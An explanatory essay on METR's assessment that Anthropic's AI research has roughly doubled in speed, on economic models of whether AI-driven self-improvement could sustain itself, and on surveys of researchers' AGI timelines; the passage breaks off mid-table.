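Outsiders can't measure acceleration directly without records that only the company holds. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, was the first detailed attempt by an independent group. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

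The investigators held about 15 interviews and received a wide range of internal data. thezvi reproduces METR's summary of the material, which included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the answers used for grading;
- historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trains and runs its models;
- computing power used for training in different areas;
- headcount, and records of which employees had contributed to which advances;
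- staff surveys, code volumes and spending on agents;
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

Two Anthropic researchers met often with the METR team and helped with the analysis. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR never tried the unreleased models itself. It had neither requested nor received access, so it relied on Anthropic's own test results.

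METR had not expected to find much acceleration. It reasoned in its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that improvements become harder to find and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power, so some other input would probably have to grow remarkably fast to speed up overall progress. By the end, most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

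### How firm is the estimate of 1.9?

The best-documented part of the assessment uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index combines many benchmarks by giving each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*. A model's expected score on a test rises with *C* − *D* along an S-shaped curve, so researchers can compare models even when no single test suits them all. METR plotted the capabilities of Anthropic's models over time and found that they had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

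METR dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees could use it. Three of these models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. The result depends heavily on these three. thezvi thinks that, from the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

A one-time jump in capability and a lasting increase in its growth rate can look identical after one year. Suppose capability had been rising by 10 points a year. A single jump of 9 points on top of the usual growth would produce a rise of 19 points in the first year and 10 in the second. A lasting change to 1.9 times the old rate would produce 19 points in both years. Scores from the newer internal models made a lasting change look more plausible to METR, but those models cover only a few months.

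The confidence interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not in the choice of models or in how the index converts test results into points. Hard tests may be closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, in which case solving them earns too many points and recent progress looks faster than it was. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores cannot rule out a very small acceleration.

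METR offers two explanations for why its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. The index may have understated what Anthropic's earlier models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep and inflate the higher estimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so comparing its models with theirs could hide some of its progress and make 1.4 too low. The public data don't settle which explanation is right.

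METR lists further reasons its overall judgement could be wrong. It might have overestimated the acceleration because Anthropic's growth was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, or because the index favours tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work could be slower. It might also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further shortly before the assessment ended, and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

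### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Even a precise measure of acceleration would not show what caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain it. It tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

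The 80% applies to the increase in speed. If the earlier rate of progress was 1, the present rate is 1.9, and AI accounts for 80% of the additional 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI's contribution, the rate would be about 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That figure would be about 1.2 times if the true acceleration is 1.3, and about 2.1 times if it is 3. This calculation counts the help AI already gave before October 2025 as part of the earlier rate.

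AI still contributed mostly by assisting people, for example by helping researchers test ideas they would once have skipped. Staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training, and METR expects such work to play a larger role soon. On this evidence, a company can speed up its research considerably while people remain in charge.

Some critics accept that Anthropic sped up but doubt that its agents were the main reason. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024 by the blogger nostalgebraist, compares Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length. Progress then continued steadily at the faster rate. Nobody attributed that change to coding agents,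 which were still too weak. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

If reinforcement learning caused both changes, Anthropic caught up with a method OpenAI had adopted earlier, and it would have no reason to expect a second doubling from the same source. This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, and may help explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes all developers.

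The timing alone doesn't establish what sustained the faster pace during 2026. Reinforcement learning might have started the acceleration while AI assistance came to account for more of it, which is close to METR's position. If Anthropic is following OpenAI's path, its progress should continue at roughly the new rate, whereas the rate should keep rising if better models are increasingly speeding up the research. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again, but these are too recent to establish which explanation is right.

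Another criticism concerns the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers need more computing power to test their ideas, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand it in proportion to the speedup from AI. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, since a company can use more computing power for experiments without making its training runs grow faster.

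Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, from people and AI together, and *K* is the computing power available for research. If both inputs rise tenfold, software progress becomes ten times as fast. More labour alone would have made it about 3.5 times as fast. In proportional terms, labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain and computing power for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% would leave AI with about 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. He adds that the conclusion does not depend on this particular equation.

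His argument depends on how much Anthropic actually expanded its experiments, and having an incentive to spend more doesn't prove that the company did. Credit is also hard to assign if the company bought more computing power because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, since neither the AI nor the computing power would have achieved the same result alone. When predicting what better agents would do, it makes sense to count the extra spending as partly their effect. Tadepalli's division is more useful to a government deciding what to restrict, because it implies that limiting computing power for research could remove much of the acceleration even if the agents stayed as capable.

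METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, or computing power for either training or experiments. However, its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view.

### What the redactions leave unchecked

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose where redactions mattered. METR said much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

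Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks and METR's reasons for crediting most of the current acceleration to AI. These are the questions on which nostalgebraist and Tadepalli disagree with METR. Outsiders can examine the benchmark estimate and its range of 1.1 to 2.9, but they cannot tell how strongly the removed evidence supports a figure near 2.

Sam McCandlish accepted in his reply to the assessment, reproduced by ETV Bharat, that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. This concern is serious because a method that speeds up one laboratory would probably speed up its rivals too. But the redactions also leave a company that is preparing to sell shares in control of the evidence about its own pace. thezvi suggests that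 Congress should ask for the full report, which would allow some independent scrutiny without publishing the methods.

The finding still has some value despite the secrecy, because METR saw the hidden material, chose its own methods and reached a conclusion it had not expected. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But a reader who accepts a doubling is relying mainly on METR's judgement, and METR says the public has to rely on that judgement much more than would be ideal.

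### Why Anthropic's own figures were lower

Anthropic published estimates before METR did. Its public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. Brinsa describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall acceleration exceeded 2. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

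| Source | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 |
| Private version of the same report | Just below 2 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, November 2026 | 1.9 |

METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes data from newer, unreleased models, as Infobae explains, and the figure for Opus 5.5 is a minimum. The last three rows therefore don't show research speeding up within weeks, and Anthropic's September estimate is compatible with METR's November one. The September evidence supported a substantial acceleration but didn't establish a sustained doubling. METR's confidence interval starts at 1.5, so it doesn't firmly establish one either.

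METR criticized how Anthropic had presented its evidence, concluding that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A statement that the factor was below 2 was technically consistent with 1.97, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2.

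### Where the companies draw their thresholds

AI companies' safety policies name levels of capability at which they will take further precautions. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra summarises the version that took effect in July 2026, which includes a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". It has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capability progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. In other words, it makes two years of progress in one.
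2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Cotra reports that Anthropic, in its filing for its share offering in early November, said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on her reading of the policy and METR's assessment, she thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

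The comparison depends on the baseline. METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI made much difference. METR also warns that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained pace was 20% higher than METR's baseline, a 1.9-fold acceleration on METR's measure would be only about 1.6-fold under the policy.

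Other parts of the wording make the threshold easier to reach. Anthropic can meet the first condition if it expects a doubling, even before any benchmark confirms one. The second requires only that AI is a plausible cause. Tadepalli's argument would complicate the second condition, because part of the acceleration would come from extra computing power that AI had made worth buying. The conditions leave room for judgement about how to classify that spending.

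Anthropic may have crossed its early warning threshold sooner than it said. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because a warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it while the danger is still low. New security measures and better monitoring take time to prepare.

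A threshold based on speed also addresses a weakness in Anthropic's February risk report, which METR said overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it. A company that waited for full automation before taking precautions could miss the period when its models began to improve unusually fast. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stood against the policy.

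The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined its levels differently. A model reaches "High" for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This threshold measures uplift, or how much a model helps researchers. A company could reach it without measurably speeding up its research if its researchers were all waiting for computing power.

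The next level, "Critical", concerns fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either an agent that surpasses human research scientists or a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The second criterion is a fivefold acceleration, well above even the threefold acceleration that METR would not have been surprised to find at Anthropic.

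## What would make the loop sustain itself?

A company could use AI to double the speed of its research and then stay at that speed for years. Economists have worked out the conditions under which research would instead keep accelerating on its own, and have begun to estimate them. Several of their central estimates fall near the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, and the data are too poor to show which side of it AI research is on.

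### Speeding up part of the work

Suppose AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that used to take a year now takes (1 − *f*) years for the unchanged part and *f*/*s* years for the rest, so the overall speed-up is

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast, a one-year project takes 0.45 + 0.046 years, a speed-up of about 2. This is one way to reconcile the twelvefold uplift reported in Anthropic's staff polls with METR's estimate that the pace of progress there has roughly doubled. If AI speeds up 80% of the work by the same factor, the overall speed-up is 3.75. The speed-up can't exceed 5 however fast AI does that 80%, because the other 20% takes as long as before.

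| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 12 times as fast | Ceiling, however fast AI becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 3.75 | 5 |
| 95% | 7.7 | 20 |
| 99% | 10.8 | 100 |

The ceiling on research speed rises faster as more of the work is automated. Raising the automated share from 55% to 80% roughly doubles the ceiling, while raising it from 95% to 99% multiplies it by five. A company could automate most of its research and see only a modest gain in speed, with the largest gains coming from the last few percent.

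This formula assumes that every project needs its parts in fixed proportions. In practice, researchers have some flexibility, for example to run many small experiments in place of a few carefully chosen ones. Tadepalli (2026) allows for this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. With the amount of flexibility he assumes, the ceiling on the speed-up at 80% automation is about 62 instead of 5, but reaching it would take unlimited AI labour. If the company's chips could run AI labour equivalent to ten times its human staff, his equation gives a speed-up of about 10.

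Tadepalli concludes that AI has to improve in two ways at once. It has to be able to do a larger share of research tasks, which he calls capability, and use less computing power for each task, which he calls efficiency. If only efficiency improves, the company gets more and more labour for the tasks AI can already do but still has to wait for people to do the rest. The company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks if only capability improves.

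In simpler models, enough weak researchers can substitute for one strong researcher. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

### Does each doubling come sooner?

If AI did all the research, doubling the efficiency of its software would let the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. They have already removed duplicated text from web data and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on, and they can't make those gains again.

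Economists compare these two effects using a number *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Quality here usually means efficiency. Each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are now working on it. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) / 2

If *r* is 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much effort, and twice the workforce completes it in 71% of the time. If *r* is 0.8, the next doubling needs 2.38 times as much effort, and twice the workforce takes 19% longer. The table starts with a doubling that takes a year and leaves out the effort wasted when many researchers duplicate each other's work.

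| *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

If *r* stayed at 2, the intervals would shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this mathematical singularity as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before then, and notes that it's unclear whether anyone in the field expects infinite growth.

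Values of *r* just above 1 produce much slower acceleration. If *r* is 1.07, the second doubling takes 11.5 months and the tenth still takes about 8. Progress would be speeding up through its own feedback, but for the first few years it would be hard to distinguish from steady growth.

In this model, AI researchers increase in number but not in intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

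Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argued that fully automating AI research could start such a process. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) then estimated its size. They gave about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They describe these figures as guesses.

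### Estimates of *r*

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both have tripled each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. It also lists other estimates of efficiency growth, which give very different values of *r* if research effort triples each year.

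| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 |

Research effort is hard to measure as well. Companies' headcounts include people who do no research, and there are no public figures for how much companies spend running AI to help with research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the returns in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability was on values above 1, but the range also included values below 1.

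Tadepalli estimates the returns to efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and the returns to capability at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both have to exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. Both did in 49% of his simulations, which drew the uncertain inputs at random. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them, so he thinks it is the more likely bottleneck.

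The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced a self-sustaining acceleration, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Better measurements of this growth inside AI companies could therefore raise or lower the 49% estimate substantially.

Tadepalli's central capability estimate is high but less secure than it looks, because he derives it from the growth of METR's time horizon and an assumption about how long research tasks take people. If agents improve faster on METR's self-contained tasks than on the open-ended parts of research, he will have overestimated how fast AI is taking over the remaining work.

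His model also includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power spent on testing their ideas, known as experiment compute. Past estimates of *r* come from years when staff and chips grew together, so they don't show what would happen if AI labour grew rapidly and experiment compute stayed fixed.

### Can more researchers make up for too few experiments?

Better researchers can design experiments more carefully and discard weak ideas before testing them. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how far one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output.

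The table shows the effect of a hundredfold increase in research labour when experiment compute stays fixed and both inputs are equally important at the start.

| σ | Increase in effective research effort | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | None |
| 2 | 30 times | None |

In Greenblatt's equation for software progress, which Tadepalli used in a separate article, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, σ equals 1 and labour has a weight of only 0.55. For progress to keep accelerating on fixed computing power, *r* would have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, which is well above most of the central estimates.

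If σ is below 1, research effort eventually reaches a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers the company runs. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that even a fixed human staff could start an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this fairly implausible.

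They tried to estimate σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they compared research compute per employee with the price of compute relative to wages. This first specification gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, if the price of compute halved relative to wages, a company would use about six times as much of it per employee.

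The second specification replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments near the scale of the company's largest models, and it gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

The two specifications give different results because they measure different prices. One uses the price of computing power, which became much cheaper relative to researchers. Companies devoted a growing share of their spending to it, as one would expect if it could replace labour. The other uses the price of an experiment near the scale of the largest models, which became more expensive relative to a researcher because those models grew so fast. If companies spent a growing share of their budget on experiments even as the price rose, researchers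 were probably not a good replacement for them.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between these results. They have better data for the first specification. But adding the size of training runs to the analysis completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if that specification were correct.

The data are weak in both cases, with only 27 observations. The researchers also assumed that research compute was always a third as large as training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the second result especially doubtful, because it implies that the number of experiments near the largest scale never changed.

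The question also depends on how well researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from small experiments. If they can do so reliably from experiments a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu hold this skill constant. AI systems that became much better at it than people could loosen the limit even if researchers and large experiments are strong complements.

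Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, perhaps using AI labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues combine the steps of the loop into one condition. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

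- the return to research, which is *r*;
- the proportional rise in research effort from a small gain in AI capability;
- the gain in capability from a small proportional rise in software efficiency.

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and by their figures doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, those 4.5 points have to double research effort for the next doubling of efficiency to arrive as quickly, or increase it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

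The actual gain appears to have been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not conclusively shown any uplift from AI. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift with Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so the next doubling takes roughly a third longer.

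Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but that it appears to be strengthening. They think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. Staff uplift also overstates the rise in research effort, because labour is only one input to research. Both problems suggest the loop was even weaker than they calculated.

However, 9% is an average over a period when AI went from assisting with coding to running experiments, so the latest models could be adding much more per point. The loop would pass the threshold if real research effort doubled over fewer than about 4.5 points. The October polls at Anthropic showed reported uplift doubling within a few months, but METR considered them very weak evidence.

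The result is also sensitive to *r*. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the highest estimate above, the threshold falls to about 7% per point and the loop already meets it. If research effort has grown fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%. Effort may well be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

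Naam thinks the shortfall is much larger and that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. In the model above, this would mean that AI had raised research effort by only about 30% to 65% since February 2025. METR's figures for Anthropic imply that progress is about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, which would fit the top of that range if progress is proportional to effort. Naam's claim is therefore plausible as an average so far, but the feedback from the newest models may differ from that average.

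The calculation leaves out several parts of Cunningham and colleagues' wider theory. One is that AI may improve some parts of training much faster than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing cost of training a model. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient and can't improve the other, total efficiency rises only 1.8 times, and further gains in the first process could never more than double it. Some parts also have limits. A chip program that already runs at half the theoretical maximum speed can become only twice as fast. Progress might then come in spurts that look self-sustaining until the easy improvements run out.

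The loop might also accelerate only a narrow set of abilities, because AI that is good at finding better algorithms is enough to keep it running. Other abilities would then lag unless the narrow systems discovered methods that also helped elsewhere, such as ways to learn from far fewer examples.

### How long does each cycle take?

Even a strong loop needs time to turn an improvement into a better successor. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a reproduction number similar to *k* in Yudkowsky's reactor analogy:

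*R* = *aχ*/*h*

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity, *χ* is the share of that effect that remains after testing, review and deployment, and *h* is how quickly further progress gets harder. As with *k*, gains multiply from one cycle to the next only if *R* is above 1.

In this model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing *R*. A company can therefore progress very fast while its feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration. It can also pass the threshold without any visible jump, because growth is slow when *R* is just above 1.

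The length of the cycle limits how fast the gains can multiply, because an extra gain can grow at most *R*-fold in each cycle. If *R* is 1.5, the gain can become 2.25 times as large in a year with six-month cycles, or about 130 times as large with one-month cycles. Shortening the time needed to train, test and deploy a model could therefore matter more than adding researchers.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite by a fixed date, is possible only if the time for each cycle shrinks towards zero. With a minimum cycle time, progress could still be faster than exponential, but only a finite number of improvements could occur before any given date. Since training runs and physical tests take time, the most extreme growth curves would probably end once companies couldn't shorten the cycle any further.

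Burtsev illustrates the effects with simulations. He assumes that without feedback, human-level AI would arrive after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years after that. He bases the first figure loosely on expert surveys.

| Strength of feedback | Years from human-level AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| Always too weak to sustain itself | 53 |
| Slightly above the threshold for a time | 12 |
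| Well above the threshold for a time | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 0.45 |

He chose the strength of the feedback and the positions of both milestones, so the scenarios aren't forecasts. But they show that a loop too weak to sustain itself can still save many years. In the third scenario, the feedback falls back below the threshold well before human-level AI arrives, yet the later interval shrinks from 72 years to 12.

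Burtsev also shows that several laboratories could pass the threshold together even if each would stay below it alone. If one laboratory publishes a better training method, its rivals can use it to find improvements that the first laboratory then adopts. Measurements from a single laboratory could miss this part of the loop.

### Chips, power and money

Much of the growth in AI has come from outside the software loop. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar of hardware grows about 1.5-fold a year, and that investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade. That rate of investment growth will be hard to sustain, because five more years of it would turn a $100 billion investment into nearly $10 trillion.

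Difficulty building data centres may also slow the growth. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion had fallen through over three years.

How much these limits matter depends on how much more computing power superintelligence would need than human-level AI. Burtsev considers a case where it needs 100 times as much, and the world has only twice what human-level AI needs when the software is ready. Computing power would then have to grow another fiftyfold, which would take about 16 years at the 28% a year he assumes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the same growth would take a little over three years.

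Efficiency gains relax these limits because they let the same chips do more work. Genewein and colleagues calculate that better hardware and algorithms could cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year, even if investment stopped growing. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This is a strong reason to doubt that a shortage of chips for running AI researchers would stop the loop.

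This reply is weaker for large experiments. If an efficiency gain lets a company's experiment chips do three times as much, it also lets the company train a final model with three times the effective computing power. As Whitfill and Wu note, the number of experiments the company can run near the final model's scale stays the same. The company could run more of them by training a smaller final model than it could otherwise, but it would then give up some of the gain.

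Some efficiency gains also appear only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and co-authors, who found faster algorithmic progress at larger scales, so better algorithms might be of limited use if the supply of chips stopped growing. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found such methods because they expected to have more chips. An AI system trying to improve itself on fixed computing power might look for different methods.

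Money could become less of a limit if AI earns enough to pay for more chips. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a chip that costs $2 an hour to run does the work of a human knowledge worker and could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. This assumes that AI can replace the whole worker, and competition would probably lower the price of the work. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but investors still provide most of the money these companies spend. A loss of investor confidence could therefore slow the expansion even while the models kept improving.

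In the full theory of Cunningham and colleagues, reinvested revenue adds to the effect of the software loop. Together they could sustain an acceleration even if better software alone could not. This acceleration would be slower, because each round would have to wait for new factories, power supplies and data centres.

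## Do practitioners judge superintelligence to be distant?

The economic evidence doesn't settle whether the self-improvement loop sustains itself, so both sides of the debate also appeal to the judgement of people who build AI. Large surveys partly support the common claim that these practitioners think superintelligence is remote. The typical published researcher puts human-level AI decades away but also sees a real chance that it will arrive much sooner. Leaders at several of the biggest AI companies talk as though self-improvement has begun.

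### What researchers have told surveys

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. For its fourth round, it emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. The researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

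For the main question, respondents estimated the year by which "high-level machine intelligence" would have a 50% chance of existing. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop are elapsed time, and the other 19 come from researchers predicting an earlier date. An older poll doesn't fit this trend. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, much the same as the latest answer. Evidently, differences in who responds can affect the forecast as much as a decade of progress does.

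The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have done unusually well in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers to its latest questions about timing, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

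The definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that could run an AI company's research but was mediocre at law would not qualify, so self-improvement could be well under way before the panel's date.

Panellists were also predicting the outcome of a vote, so somebody who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will be slow to recognise it should give a later year. The Forecasting Research Institute has already had to correct its reporting of an earlier question of this kind, after critics objected that it had presented predictions about other panellists' views as the experts' own probabilities.

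Neither survey's main question is about superintelligence. Sentinel, a team of forecasters, asked its members about it in 2026, defining it as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Assuming no slowdown and no catastrophe, they gave dates from 2028 to 2050, with a median of 2039. They expected superintelligence about a decade before the other panel's experts expected AGI.

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI (Fortune, 2025). People who doubt that AGI is close often cite this result, but it predates most of the recent progress in agents. The question was also about scaling, not about when AGI will arrive, and a researcher can doubt that scaling will work while expecting someone to find a better method soon.

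### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2098, 56 years after the 2042 date for high-level machine intelligence. The gap is puzzling because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and in how it asked the questions may contribute. People can therefore cite the same survey for or against the claim that researchers think advanced AI is distant, depending on which date they choose.

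A late median forecast can also leave a substantial chance of early arrival. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, for the previous round. According to the journal version of their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027, about four years after the survey.

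The same is true of the 2026 panel. Its experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, if it arrives before 2100 at all. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives rough overall probabilities:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
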